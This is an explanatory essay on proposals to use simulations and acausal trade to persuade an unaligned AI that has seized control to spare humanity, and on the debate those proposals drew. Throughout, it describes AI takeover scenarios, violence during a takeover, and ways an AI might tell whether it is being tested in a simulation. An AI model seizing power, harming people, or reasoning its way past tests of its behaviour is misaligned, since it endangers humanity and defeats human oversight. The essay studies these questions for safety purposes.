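# Using simulations to persuade an unaligned AI to spare humanity

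## Where the idea came from and what it assumes

Since 2007, a handful of writers on AI risk have argued that an AI with goals its makers never intended might leave humans alive even after taking control of the world. It might do so if it suspected that the world was a simulation, and that whoever ran the simulation would reward it for sparing the people inside. The idea draws on decision theory, the study of rational choice, and its proponents mean it as a last resort in case every other precaution fails.

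The usual example of an unaligned AI is the paperclip maximizer, a machine whose only goal is to have as many paperclips as possible. It could kill people without hating them. *Message to Any Future AI* (Turchin, 2021) gives two practical reasons it would have to do so: they might switch it off, and it could use their atoms. If the machine went on to settle other galaxies, the Earth would be a tiny fraction of what it owned, but using the Earth would still yield more paperclips than sparing it. Someone therefore has to make sparing the Earth worth more to the AI than the Earth itself.

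### From deterrence to payment

The earliest version of the idea that Matolcsi knew of when writing *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024) was Rolf Nelson's 2007 post to SL4, a mailing list about superintelligent AI and other far-future technology. Nelson imagined two futures. In one, people build a friendly AI in 2040 and all is well. In the other, they release a rogue AI that is about to convert the Earth into computing hardware so it can calculate something to 400 decimal places.

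Nelson publicly promised, decades in advance, that if the friendly AI came, he would ask it to build a copy of the rogue AI that might have existed. The copy would have the same goals, beliefs and observations, and would run up to the point where it decides whether to destroy mankind. If it went ahead, he would shut it down before it finished its calculation. If it rewrote itself to be friendly, he would let it finish. A real rogue AI that had read the whole internet, including Nelson's promise, could not tell whether it was the original in 2040 or the copy in 2050.

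Philosophers had already considered a similar argument aimed at people. Nelson (2007), in *Adam Elga on deterrence*, pointed to a 2004 paper in which the philosopher Elga considers a villain called Dr. Evil, who cannot be sure that he isn't a duplicate who will be tortured if he refuses to surrender. Elga concluded that Dr. Evil should surrender, but admitted some discomfort with that conclusion. Nelson suspected that Elga would not surrender in the same situation.

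Elsewhere on his blog, Nelson scored a takeover that tramples humanity as 1 for the AI and a takeover that leaves people reasonable autonomy as 0.999. In the simulation, an AI that tramples humanity gets 0. If the AI gives probability *p* to being in the simulation, trampling is worth 1 − *p* and restraint is worth 0.999 either way, so restraint is the better choice once *p* passes one in a thousand. Every later version relies on this point, that the AI gives up so little by showing restraint that a small doubt is enough to persuade it.

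Nelson thought humanity would have to be pretty lucky for the plan to work. Five years later, in *Things that could go wrong (version 2)*, Nelson (2012) listed ways it could fail, a list that anticipated the later debate. People might not bother to run the simulations if things turned out well. The AI might treat the scheme as coercion and ignore it on principle. What people were willing to give the AI might also be worth less to it than what it would lose by changing its behaviour.

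Other contributors to the mailing-list thread changed the plan from one-sided deterrence to cooperation between the friendly AI and the rogue one. This matters because many decision theorists think a sophisticated agent would refuse threats as a policy, since an agent known to give in attracts more of them. In decision theory, a *threat* is an offer that someone makes only because they expect the other side to give in, and that leaves the other side worse off than no offer at all. Rewarding good behaviour does not obviously give an agent the same reason to refuse.

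Nick Bostrom named the idea "anthropic capture" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, places it among the methods of capability control, along with boxing an AI in and stunting its intellect. Bostrom argues that an AI that has just become superintelligent uses a small part of one planet's resources, so a mature civilization could simulate great numbers of such AIs with very little of its own. If even a modest share of mature civilizations did so, a young AI should take seriously the chance that it is not in base reality, the physical world that no one is simulating.

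In Bostrom's view, the AI's response depends on whether its goals can be fully satisfied. An AI that would be content with forty-five virtual paperclips can get everything it wants inside a simulation, so it will try hard to please a possible simulator. An AI that always wants more paperclips, and values each as much as the last, may disregard the possibility that it is in a simulation. It could affect very little there and a great deal in base reality, so it acts as though it were in base reality. This reasoning holds only if the simulation's makers offer nothing large. If they would give real resources, outside the simulation, to an AI that spares the simulated humans, even an AI that always wants more has something to gain. The 2024 dispute centered on this case.

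Turchin instead wrote to the AI directly. The 2021 version of his message gives around forty arguments for keeping humans alive, which he hopes an AI will read early in its development, before it has settled on a course of action. He asks for one millionth of the AI's resources, which would be the energy of about 100,000 stars if the AI controlled a galaxy. Turchin saw that the AI might not believe Nelson would ever have a friendly AI to carry out his promise, so he made an argument that doesn't require one. He argues that the AI should worry that it is in a simulation with an unknown number of levels, whose unknown makers are testing its benevolence.

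This replaces an implausible step in the argument with a vaguer one. Nelson could at least say who would run the simulation and why they would reward kindness to humans. Turchin answers the objection that unknown simulators might just as well reward cruelty by arguing that killing everyone is irreversible, while an AI that holds off can change its mind later. That is a decent reason for the AI to delay, but a weaker reason for it to spare humanity forever.

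### Trading without contact

The proposal can also be described as acausal trade, an exchange between parties who cannot communicate and who each act on a prediction of what the other does. Suppose Ana and Ben live in countries with no contact, and each has ten plots of land. Ana loves roses and Ben loves tulips. Each plot of their favourite flower at home is worth 1 point to them, and a single plot of it in the other country is worth 5, because each wants the flower to grow in both places. They score 10 each if they plant only their own favourites, but 9 + 5 = 14 each if both give one plot to the other's flower.

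Ana and Ben exchange no messages. But suppose each knows the other well enough to predict them reliably, and each follows the rule "I plant the other's flower if and only if they plant mine". If Ana cheated and kept all ten plots for roses, Ben would have predicted it, and she would get 10 instead of 14. So she plants the tulips. The trade works only if each side cares about events it will never see, and each side's choice depends on what the other really does rather than on a hopeful guess.

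Ana stands for the survivors and Ben for an unaligned AI. Survivors are civilizations, human or alien, that solved alignment and so have resources to spend. They would like people to go on living on an Earth where alignment failed, and the AI there would like some paperclips in the survivors' world. Matolcsi thinks the simulation story and the trade story are basically the same proposal, but finds the simulation version less confusing.

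Whether an agent accepts such trades depends on how it makes decisions, and the standard test is Newcomb's problem. A reliable predictor fills two boxes before you choose whether to take both or only the closed one. The open box holds $1,000. The closed box holds $1 million if the predictor expected you to take only that box, and nothing if it expected you to take both.

An agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT) chooses the act with the best causal effects. Nothing it does now can change what is in the closed box, so it takes both boxes and usually gets $1,000. An agent that follows evidential decision theory (EDT) chooses the act that would be the best news about its situation. Taking only the closed box is strong evidence that the million is inside, so it takes only that box. An agent that follows updateless or functional decision theory (UDT or FDT) also takes one box, but for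 a different reason. It chooses the policy or decision procedure that would do best, counting every place where someone runs or predicts that procedure, including the predictor's forecast. The predictor only needs to be right more than 50.05% of the time for one box to have the higher expected payoff with these prizes.

EDT and UDT lead to different choices if the million-dollar box is transparent and the predictor fills it only for people who would leave the $1,000 behind even when they can see the million. An EDT agent that sees the million can learn nothing more about the box from its own choice, so it takes both boxes. Because the predictor foresees this, the agent will rarely find the million there. A UDT agent leaves the $1,000 behind, because that policy gets the box filled. An AI that knows for certain that it is in base reality is in much the same position as someone looking at the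 full box.

The idea also draws on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which a quantum event with two possible outcomes produces both, in separate branches. Each branch has a weight, or measure, which is its share of the whole. A fair quantum coin toss produces two branches of weight 1/2, and ten heads in a row has weight 1/1024. If humanity solves alignment in some branches and fails in others, the survivors could be people nearly identical to us. An AI in a failed branch that cares about paperclips in every branch would then value the survivors' offer roughly in proportion to the weight of their branches, because it cares less about paperclips in a low-weight branch.

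### Soares's objections of 2022

By 2022 some people were making a looser version of this argument. They reasoned that sophisticated AIs would use UDT or something like it, that such agents cooperate, and that an AI might therefore leave humanity a few stars. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, argued against it in a post called "Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things".

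Soares's main point is that these agents are not generous. They take one box in Newcomb's problem because that gets them more money. If the predictor fills the closed box without regard to what they will do, they take both. In a prisoner's dilemma against a rock with "cooperate" written on it, such an agent defects, since the rock will cooperate anyway. Soares thinks humanity is on course to be in the rock's position, because people who release an AI without being able to tell whether it will keep a bargain have given it no reason to keep one. People who could read its mind well enough to tell could probably build an aligned AI, and would not need the bargain.

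He then went through the simulation plans. One was to train a young AI in a series of ever more elaborate simulations, so that it is never sure it has reached the real world. Soares replied that the AI would know, because reality contains vastly more computing power than any simulation people can run today, and because some things are very hard to fake, such as the way a real stock market responds to a superintelligence's trades. This looks right for simulations run on present technology, but it is a much weaker argument against those that a civilization with the resources of many galaxies might run.

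Another plan had humanity ask the AI for half the reachable universe, then use that half to run copies of the AI and reward the ones that cooperated. Soares calculated that an AI that keeps everything gets one universe of paperclips, while an AI that hands over half and gets 1% of the universe back ends up with 0.51. The AI would lose by the deal unless humans returned the whole half. Humans would also need that half to run the copies, so an AI that refuses has no reason to wonder about them, because nobody will have the resources to run any. Soares rejected a variant in which humans punish copies that refuse, because he considered it a threat.

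These arguments work, and Matolcsi accepts nearly all of them. But much of the post is about asking for half the universe, and a planet is a much smaller request. Soares dealt more briefly with the possibility that someone outside our world is already running simulations. He granted that some copies of us are probably in simulations, though likely a small share, but he saw no reason why the simulators should reward kindness to humans rather than something else, such as skill at making corkscrews. Matolcsi calls this the closest thing in the post to an objection to his plan.

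In the comments, a reader asked whether nearby branches where humanity succeeds at alignment could trade with the branches where it fails, since the successes should have comparable weight if alignment isn't hopeless. Soares guessed that the trade wouldn't be worthwhile for the survivors, because those who want a flourishing universe can use their resources in their own branch. They would also have trouble working out which AIs to trade with, because AIs in the failed branches would want many different things, such as paperclips or giant gold obelisks.

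He also warned against treating one's own uncertainty as a measure of branch weights. A person may give humanity a 20% chance even if the share of branches from here that end well isn't 20%, just as someone may be unsure of a distant digit of pi though it is the same in every branch. Soares suspected that the result was heavily overdetermined, so that nearly all branches would end the same way, whether well or badly. If survival required 75 quantum coincidences, each with even odds, the survivors' branches would have a weight of 1 in 2^75. The survivors would then have to give up about 4 × 10^22 stars for each star they wanted to save, so they could hardly save even one.

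Soares still allowed that the surviving branches might spend some stars on a mixture of things that unaligned AIs might want, and that humans would get an asteroid in lots of places in return. That would take low transaction costs, sharply diminishing returns to extra resources, and enough ability on each side to see what the other was doing, and he thought it looked "pretty dicey". Matolcsi reads this as Soares "grudgingly" agreeing that the plan might work, and was baffled that it appeared only in the comments. "Agreeing" is a bit strong given how many conditions Soares attached, but he had moved from saying that the trade made no sense to saying that its terms were probably wrong.

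The argument resumed in September 2024, when Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute where Soares works, disputed the claim that a superintelligence would leave the Earth alone because the solar system is so big. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky (2024) estimated that leaving the Earth its sunlight would mean giving up about 4.5 × 10^-10 of such an AI's income. He compared this to asking Bernard Arnault, the luxury-goods billionaire, for $77 of his $170 billion, which Arnault does not give people just because they ask. Matolcsi wrote his post at the end of that month. He thought that Soares had refuted only the weaker versions of the simulation argument and that nobody had yet written down the strongest, in which survivors offer some of their own resources and ask for a single planet.

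## Matolcsi's proposal and its price

*You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* begins with a future in which humanity has built an aligned superintelligence and settled a large part of the universe. Matolcsi proposes that people in this future spend a small fraction of their resources on simulating other societies, each about to build its first very powerful AI.

The simulations have to fool an AI at the stage when it is clever enough to take over its world but hasn't yet built the far larger minds that might detect the deception. Matolcsi expects computer simulations to be good enough. If they aren't, the survivors could set aside real planets, let life evolve there, watch it with tiny robots, and put a false sky around each planet to hide what is happening to other stars.

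In some of these worlds an unaligned AI takes over, and the survivors watch what it does next. To earn the reward, it must stop anyone from building another dangerous AI and otherwise leave the humans unharmed. It must then rewrite its code so that it will never harm them and will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. It may intervene only as much as needed to keep them from wiping themselves out with new technology.

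Matolcsi deals with the problem of the transparent box by requiring the AI to bind itself permanently before it knows enough to work out whether it is in a simulation. Before it does so, it also may not run tests, such as building much smarter successors or colonizing space on a scale that would force the simulators to create a far bigger world. Afterwards it can conquer the universe. As its territory grows, it will become more confident that nobody is simulating it, since few simulators would bother with a world that large, but by then it can no longer harm the people on Earth.

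The AI may find it difficult to rewrite its own goals reliably, because it would have to solve an alignment problem of its own. Matolcsi lets it take as long as it needs. He thinks this work would be a small extra burden for the AI, because a sensible AI would want to solve that problem anyway before it built anything smarter than itself.

If the AI complies, the survivors check its work, reveal themselves, and give it 10 planets in their own universe to use as it likes, within limits such as not torturing sentient beings. If it harms the humans or starts testing, they stop it, and the best it can expect is a server to run on. Matolcsi includes the server partly as a kindness and partly so that every AI gains from having existed and none has grounds to treat the offer as a threat and refuse it on principle.

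He also sketches a scale of rewards. The AI loses part of the 10 planets in proportion to how many people it kills while taking over, but still gets 2 if it permanently leaves some humans alive and free, or if it kills everyone physically but keeps them running as conscious digital copies. It can earn 10 more by improving the Earth in ways that its inhabitants don't really object to and that Matolcsi's future self approves of. An AI with a goal he finds repugnant would have to negotiate. For example, one whose goal was fox-hunting might get 30 planets on condition that it hunted robot foxes that feel nothing.

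Matolcsi hoped for much more from an AI that wanted only to survive or to finish some limited task. Under his proposal, such an AI would be certain to survive if it handed its world to an AI aligned with humans, would have a 50% chance if it only spared the humans, and would have at most a 25% chance if it did neither. He later accepted that this part of the proposal would probably fail, because other simulators could make competing offers to the same AI.

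Matolcsi's plan is really a purchase rather than a trick. In a footnote, he describes it as "ultimately just us in more successful worlds paying for our salvation in unluckier worlds", and says he borrowed the word "bamboozling", which Soares had used for such plans in 2022, because it sounded cool. The plan's success depends on the price and on whether anyone will pay it.

### When the AI should accept

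Let *p* be the AI's probability that it is in a paying simulation, *c* the cost of sparing the Earth if it is in base reality, and *R* the reward if it is in the simulation. Sparing a simulated Earth costs it nothing that it could have kept. So compliance gains it *R* with probability *p* and loses it *c* with probability 1 − *p*, and it should comply when

*pR* > (1 − *p*)*c*, which is the same as *p* > *c* / (*c* + *R*).

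If the Earth is worth 1 planet and the reward is 10, then *p* must exceed 1/11, or about 9%. If the reward is 100 planets, *p* only has to exceed 1/101, so the survivors can persuade a more sceptical AI by offering more planets. Matolcsi says that 10 is a made-up number, which the survivors would adjust once they had estimated how likely alignment was to succeed. He would also run more simulations to raise *p*, though several of his critics deny that the number of simulations should matter.

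The calculation assumes that the AI values every planet equally, wherever it is. For an AI whose goals can be fully satisfied, like the one Bostrom described, a much smaller *p* would be enough. The calculation also assumes that the AI takes such reasoning seriously. Matolcsi admits that it might not, since some politically shrewd people would never give up a real planet for the sake of simulators they had never seen.

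### The cost of a slower start

The Earth is a trivial part of the universe, but the AI has to start there. The fastest way to settle space might be to turn the whole planet into a factory for probes, which would probably leave it uninhabitable. If so, sparing humanity would delay the AI's expansion, and Matolcsi lists this delay as a possible real disadvantage of the deal for the AI.

Matolcsi takes the size of the reachable universe from the philosopher Toby Ord, whose paper *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021) calculates how much of the universe a civilization starting from Earth could ever affect. Because the expansion of space is accelerating, even light that leaves today can never reach galaxies more than about 16.5 billion light years away. About 20 billion galaxies lie within that limit, and about three of them move beyond it each year.

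Three galaxies are worth vastly more than 10 planets, but a year's delay loses only about one part in 5 billion of the reachable universe, and a million years' delay loses one part in 5,000. Ord concluded that humanity should be in hardly any hurry, since a year's delay is worthwhile if it raises the chance of success by one part in 5 billion. Matolcsi similarly says that the AI would be wise to spend time thinking before it launched probes that it might lose control of, and that it could build its factories on Mars in the meantime.

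The loss is greater if alien civilizations are expanding towards us, because they will take whatever the AI is too slow to claim. Matolcsi reasons that the nearest ones are probably at least 100 million light years away, since otherwise they would probably have conquered the Earth already. He concludes that a year's delay deprives the AI of at most one part in 100 million of what it could reach. This is the right order of magnitude, although taking one light year off the radius of a sphere that size removes about three parts in 100 million of its volume.

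He thinks survivors could easily spare one part in 10 million of their resources for this. That is again ten times what the AI gives up, so the AI should still comply once *p* passes 1/11. But the amount offered is now far larger. Ord estimates that between 10^21 and 10^23 stars are reachable, so one part in 10 million is at least 100 trillion stars.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, agreed with most of the post but thought its talk of a few planets was misleading. He put the relevant share of resources at between one part in a billion and one part in 10 million. Changing how the AI takes over, rather than what it does once in control, would require a much larger share. So would sparing humans while several AIs were competing and none could risk falling behind.

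A year later Greenblatt gave a lower baseline estimate of what an AI would give up by sparing humanity. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, he guesses that keeping people alive would probably slow the AI's expansion by less than a month and take well under a billionth of the resources that AIs will eventually control. He still expects the sacrifice to be larger if AIs are racing one another, or if the AI is so impatient that a month's delay matters a great deal to it. He adds that people and organizations rarely get around to very small goals that need few resources but are unrelated to anything else they are doing, and an AI might not either.

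Keeping people only as digital copies might cost as little as a trillionth. If Matolcsi's scale of payments lets an AI collect a reward for copies, the AI will choose them unless the extra reward for living bodies covers their extra cost, and a difference of 8 planets would be far too small to do that.

### The risk of leaving people alive

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought that lost galaxies would be the smaller part of the AI's expected loss from sparing humanity, and that much of the loss would come from the risk to its victory. In every extra year that the AI spends on an Earth it cannot fully convert, someone might build a hostile rival, or an asteroid might destroy it. Habryka did not estimate this risk, but if sparing humans added even a one-in-a-million chance that the AI would lose everything, the expected loss would be a hundred times Matolcsi's worst case for a year's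 delay.

Before Habryka raised this danger, Matolcsi had calculated how few people would need to contribute to compensate the AI for a year's delay. If everyone alive today ends up with an equal share of the universe, just 80 people would together hold one part in 100 million, though he added that they would need somewhat more to leave the AI a margin. The table extends his calculation to other losses, with the survivors giving the AI ten times what it loses. The last two rows illustrate Habryka's point, and nobody in the debate estimated those risks.

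| What sparing humans costs the AI | Share of its resources | Payment at ten to one | People giving their whole share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under a month's delay (Redwood Research) | under 1 in 1 billion | under 1 in 100 million | under 80 |
| A year's delay with alien rivals (Matolcsi) | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10 million | 800 |
| An added 1-in-a-million risk of defeat | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100,000 | 80,000 |
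| An added 1-in-1,000 risk of defeat | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 80 million |

Which row applies depends on how far ahead the AI is. Habryka granted that leaving people alive might take fairly little from an AI that had somehow guaranteed its victory, although he still wouldn't think it worthwhile. Matolcsi conceded that the AI might be very violent until it could stop anyone from building a rival, but he didn't see how hunting down everyone in Argentina would help it do that. That seems right for an AI that is far stronger than everyone else, but one that had only just won, and could still lose, would have much better reason to see every surviving programmer as a danger.

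Even if the AI accepts the deal, it may kill many people on the way to power. Matolcsi thinks it would have no reason to drop nuclear weapons on Papua New Guinea, but his argument doesn't rule out dropping them on the United States if that helped it win. The fine for killing people comes out of 10 planets, while winning in base reality gets the AI the universe. With at least 10^21 stars available, an extra chance of one in 10^20 of getting them all is worth at least ten stars. The survivors could set a larger fine, but it would have to compete with the AI's whole reason for taking over. Greenblatt guessed in 2025 that, if the AI's industrial expansion didn't wipe out humanity, the takeover itself would kill about a quarter of people on average.

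### Whether anyone would pay

A total utilitarian, who judges outcomes by the total amount of wellbeing in them, would reject the deal because it saves one planet by giving up ten that could have been full of happy people. Matolcsi agrees that the deal is bad by that standard, and says he has become more sympathetic to the standard. But like most people, he also doesn't want his friends and their children to be killed. He pictures his moral beliefs as factions in a parliament, where the factions with common-sense views like this one hold far more than one in 100 million of the seats.

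Habryka wasn't sure he would want to spend his resources this way even if he cared about the Earth's survival. Survivors who wanted another Earth could simulate one, or build one as a nature reserve in their own universe, which seemed to him much easier than bargaining with an AI somewhere else. This is a good reply to someone who wants more worlds with people in them, but it doesn't do much to address Matolcsi's concern, which is for the particular people in the failed world to go on living. Matolcsi concedes that his preference may turn out to be incoherent, but he expects every moral theory to turn out that way eventually.

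Soares had suggested that one big universe might be more than twice as good as two small ones, much as two people have more fun together in one room than alone in separate rooms. Matolcsi replied that people who think so needn't contribute to saving the Earth. He didn't think a future sounded very glorious if nobody in it wanted to save the Earth, or if nobody was free to. He was also annoyed that people who warn parents that AI will almost certainly kill their children might then begrudge a billionth of the universe to prevent it.

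Matolcsi meant his own willingness to give up resources to help the scheme work. He says he published *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* mainly as evidence for a future AI, which might read it and conclude that people like him run such simulations when they get the chance. He therefore wanted to commit in advance, and much of the discussion under the post was about whether he should or could do so.

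Buck Shlegeris, who heads Redwood Research, told Matolcsi not to commit to the scheme now. He wrote that acausal trade is "potentially really scary" and that it would be better to promise only to think the argument through once superintelligence exists, and to carry out the scheme if it still looks good. Part of the worry is that someone known to reward distant strangers for good behaviour might also attract blackmailers.

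Wei Dai, who devised updateless decision theory, thought that nothing we do today can bind our later selves. We therefore don't know whether they will run the simulations, and he thought this greatly weakened the argument. Matolcsi explained that he wanted his present self to yell at his future self. A million years after everything had turned out fine, he might no longer feel the fear and might decide that ten good planets were too much to give up. Dai compared this to a child vowing to spend any future fortune on comic books and action figures, a vow the adult would ignore.

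Matolcsi liked the comparison. He thought a rich adult who had solemnly promised to spend one part in 100 million of his money on action figures would usually do it. For a billionaire, that comes to $10. Dai answered that $10 feels like nothing to a billionaire only because extra money is worth less to people who already have a lot of it. He argued that for future utilitarians, the last planet they fill with happy lives will be worth as much as the first, and one part in 100 million will be at least 10 trillion stars. He also doubted that they would think they owed their former selves anything.

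Dai is right that the promise has no force of its own, but the AI doesn't need to be sure that humans will keep it. Turchin suggested in the same discussion that a young AI, unsure whether humans would keep their word, would put the chance at one half and still want the deal. If simulated AIs have only an even chance of receiving their 10 planets, the reward is worth 5 planets on average, and the AI should comply once its probability of being in such a simulation exceeds 1/6 instead of 1/11. One half is only a guess, and Turchin gave no reason why the true chance couldn't be far lower.

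Greenblatt thought that commitments to compensate the AI help mainly people who follow EDT and care more about their own world than about others, because making one is favourable evidence about what people elsewhere are doing. In his view, people who care about other worlds as much as their own can compensate the AI when the time comes, and people who follow UDT will do so without having promised. He also saw some use in stating clearly what humans might offer, because that makes their behaviour easier for an AI to predict.

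Matolcsi had said that he would report within two weeks whether he still stood by his plan, and the promise he eventually made was weaker. He agreed with Shlegeris that nobody should commit to specific actions until people understand how to handle blackmail. He promised that if humanity wins and he lives to see it, he will remember how frightening the uncertainty was, argue for something like the scheme and, if necessary, spend a significant fraction of his own resources on it. This holds only if no new objection has turned up and the scheme requires no sacrifice beyond leaving a small part of the universe unused. He invited others who fear AI, and who aren't strict utilitarians, to post similar promises. Such promises are weak evidence of what people will do with galaxies, but they show that some people today would like to give up resources for the scheme. Unless the risk of defeat is high,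 it needs only a few people who still feel that way later.

### What the survivors owe the simulated

The scheme involves creating whole worlds in which an AI seizes power, perhaps with great violence. Matolcsi holds that every being the survivors create should end up happy to have been created. He would prefer the simulated humans and animals to be actors from outside the simulation, or p-zombies, which behave exactly like conscious beings but experience nothing. If the AI would notice the difference, the survivors must use conscious people and give them an afterlife good enough that even those who suffered badly are grateful in the end. He admits that not everyone believes such harm can be compensated.

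The AI itself can't be an actor. If the survivors refused to simulate conscious AIs, then a conscious AI in base reality would know that it wasn't in one of their simulations and would have nothing to gain by sparing anyone. So the survivors have to accept that the simulated AI may have feelings, and treat it decently even when it refuses to cooperate.

The rule also creates a risk. If people in base reality build an AI that is constantly miserable but still wants to keep making paperclips, it could reason that kind simulators would never have created anything like it, conclude that it is in the real world, and kill everyone. Matolcsi thinks such an AI is unlikely, and he would rather accept that risk than create miserable minds on purpose.

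## Whether simulations should sway the AI

Matolcsi planned to run so many simulations that a young AI would think it more likely to be in one of them than in base reality. In the comments on *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Soares argued that the number of simulations makes no difference. Suppose humanity survives in only one branch in a billion, and the survivors there simulate the AI a trillion times. Weighted by branch, there are then a thousand simulated AIs for every one in base reality, so an AI that went by that ratio would conclude that it was probably simulated. But an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible across all of reality has no reason to go by that ratio. It can have a whole universe of paperclips by taking the universe in front of it. The survivors could offer at most everything they own, which is worth a billionth as much.

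Greenblatt pointed out that the survivors would be asking for one planet, not the universe, and Soares withdrew the example as an objection to that request. Even at a billionth of the weight, the survivors' offer would be worth more than one planet if they gave up slightly more than a billion planets of their own.

Soares maintained his point about counting, and simple algebra supports it. Say the survivors' branches have *w* times the weight of the AI's, and the survivors divide a budget of *B* planets equally among *n* simulations. The odds that the AI is in a simulation are *wn* to 1, and each simulation offers a reward of *B*/*n* planets. Multiplying the odds by the reward cancels *n*, so the AI should spare the Earth if *wB* is greater than what it would give up by doing so. Doubling the number of simulations doubles the odds that the AI is in one but halves the reward in each. Matolcsi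 agreed that, for an AI that maximizes an expected total, a million simulations offering 10 planets each are no better than one offering 10 million.

### Counter-simulations

Another commenter, Lucius Bushnaq, pointed out that an AI that won could also run simulations of its own early history, set in worlds where nobody rewards it for sparing people. Suppose humanity has one chance in a thousand of winning, and the survivors run a million simulations. The branches where the AI wins have about a thousand times the weight of those where humanity wins. If the AI runs 100,000 simulations in each of its branches, its simulations outnumber the survivors' by about a hundred to one after weighting.

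Bushnaq doubted that this arms race would happen, because he expected a sensible AI to ignore both sets of simulations. He compared the situation to Alice and Bob negotiating over a pie. If Alice would almost certainly win a fight for it, Bob can expect only a small slice, roughly in proportion to his chance of winning. Humanity's slice might keep people alive for a billion years or for only one, and Bushnaq saw no way for simulations to enlarge it. Greenblatt accepted the reasoning but thought a very small slice, perhaps one part in 100 million of the expected resources, would be enough to keep people from being killed.

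Matolcsi replied that running the counter-simulations would take fewer resources than rewarding the copies of the AI inside them, and that the AI would have to offer a larger reward than humanity did. This seems right, because the AI gains nothing by killing people in a counter-simulation with no reward. It can therefore ignore that possibility and compare only the simulations that offer a reward with base reality. A victorious paperclip maximizer couldn't do much better by rewarding copies of itself for killing, because the planets it gave them would have become paperclips anyway.

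An AI that cares mostly about its own survival is a harder case, because it might conquer the universe, simulate its youth many times, and give every copy a long life. Matolcsi admitted that he didn't know how to reason about this strategy. He still thought such an AI would leave people alive, since that takes so few resources and improves its chances of survival if humans are running the simulation.

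Other simulators might want something else. A commenter, TsviBT, asked why people shouldn't stop mistreating crows at once, in case the simulators are descended from crows that took over another world. Matolcsi doubted that many simulators would set up a world to reward kindness to crows. He said that no crow 50 million years ago feared losing to the primates and wished for a scheme to protect its family, whereas some human survivors would remember being afraid of AI.

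### Whether the plan is a threat

Soares also considered an AI that weighs its experiences by how many copies of it have them. If nobody simulates this AI, nearly all its experience is of owning a universe, but if the survivors simulate it a trillion times, nearly all its experience is of living in a small world and hoping for 10 planets. The simulations make the AI worse off, and the survivors would not run them if they expected it to refuse. That makes the plan a threat in the technical sense, and Soares thought a sane AI would ignore it.

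Soares therefore saw a dilemma for Matolcsi. The number of simulations doesn't matter to an AI that cares about the outside world, while an AI that does care about the number will ignore the offer. The simulations could still work on an AI that was confused in just the right way, but Soares thought people were about as able to produce that confusion as to produce an aligned AI.

Matolcsi answered that he was bargaining with paperclip maximizers and had never threatened to destroy any paperclips. Each simulation gives such an AI another chance to earn planets and takes nothing from it if it refuses. This is a good answer for an AI that wants paperclips, but it doesn't help with one that averages over its own experiences, because time on even a comfortable server lowers the average.

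Matolcsi also thought his critics were strangely confident that the first AI to take over would be an ideal reasoner. It might follow CDT, as he believed many humans do. Such an AI would ignore a bargain that rested only on prediction, because nothing it did now could cause distant survivors to reward it. But if it might be in a simulation that offered the reward, sparing people could directly cause it to receive that reward. He therefore wanted the survivors to run real simulations, so that AIs less keen on acausal trade than LessWrong's most prolific users would still accept the bargain. Splitting the reward among a million simulations would require almost no extra resources, and the survivors might have to run some anyway to find out what AIs do.

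Habryka disagreed that CDT is common among humans, citing how people respond to threats. He considered mass simulation a distraction from the trade itself, and warned that anyone who fooled young superintelligences could expect mature ones to retaliate.

Greenblatt thought the simulations were unnecessary for an AI that follows EDT or UDT and values each extra planet about equally. The survivors would only need to predict its choice accurately. If they could do this without simulating it, they would also avoid creating minds that might suffer. If the number of its simulated copies could sway an AI, anyone with enough computing power could simulate it and demand something. Greenblatt expected rival simulators to take everything it had, so humanity would end up bargaining with them instead. Matolcsi hoped the AI would think of humanity's descendants before any other simulators, and so make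 its promise to humanity before anyone else exploited it.

Greenblatt himself noticed that prediction alone has a weakness too. Sparing people sets an AI back most during its takeover and just afterwards, when it may not yet be able to predict what distant survivors will do. The survivors would know that its early choices didn't depend on theirs, so the trade could fail. He thought a well-specified binding commitment might solve this, though other branches or aliens would have to make similar ones.

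Matolcsi suggested further measures in case the AI thinks humanity never had much chance of solving alignment. The survivors could simulate humans who were even less prepared than we are, so that the AI would suspect that more competent versions existed outside the simulation. They could also simulate smaller universes, so that it would suspect that a larger one existed. Or they could tamper with the simulated AI's reasoning so that it underestimated humanity's chances, which would give a real AI reason to distrust its own low estimate, though Matolcsi wasn't sure that this was ethical. Greenblatt thought that such measures would matter only to an AI that followed CDT or was otherwise bad at decision theory.

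### Whether a real AI could tell

A dispute over whether an AI in base reality could ever have good reason to think it was simulated led to a bet. Soares argued that the survivors would simulate the wrong AIs. They would never have met the AI that took over in a failed branch, so they would have to guess what it was like. They could easily invent plausible AIs, but they couldn't tell which ones would really arise under physics.

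Soares compared the problem to a box of gas. Someone once squeezed all the gas into one corner, and it has since spread through the box. Anyone can write down a plausible arrangement of the particles as they are now, but almost none of these invented arrangements would gather in the corner again if run backwards, as the real one would. To find one that did, you would more or less have to simulate the gas from the beginning. Soares thought the survivors would similarly have to start their simulation near the big bang to pick out the AIs that really arise.

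Entropy measures how widely a guess is spread, and each extra bit doubles the number of possibilities. If the survivors' guess has *N* more bits of entropy than reality does, only about one simulation in 2^*N* matches an AI that physics produces. Soares thought *N* was probably above 50 and could easily be 1,000. Even at 50, less than one simulation in 10^15 would match. A real AI that saw a world of the kind physics produces should then be almost certain that it was real. To change its mind, the survivors would have to simulate an astronomical number of AIs, and they wouldn't have enough planets to give each one 10.

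Matolcsi replied that the AI is as ignorant as the survivors. If half of all civilizations solve alignment, and each of those runs two simulations in which an AI takes over, there are two simulated AIs for every real one that takes over. An AI that knows only this should assign a probability of 2/3 to being simulated. Suppose it then learns that gravity on its planet is 9.8 metres per second squared, that its makers have two eyes, and that one of them is called Sam Altman. Some of these facts might be very unlikely in base reality, but the AI can't tell which. As far as the AI knows, each fact is equally likely whether the AI is real or simulated, so its probability of being simulated stays at 2/3.

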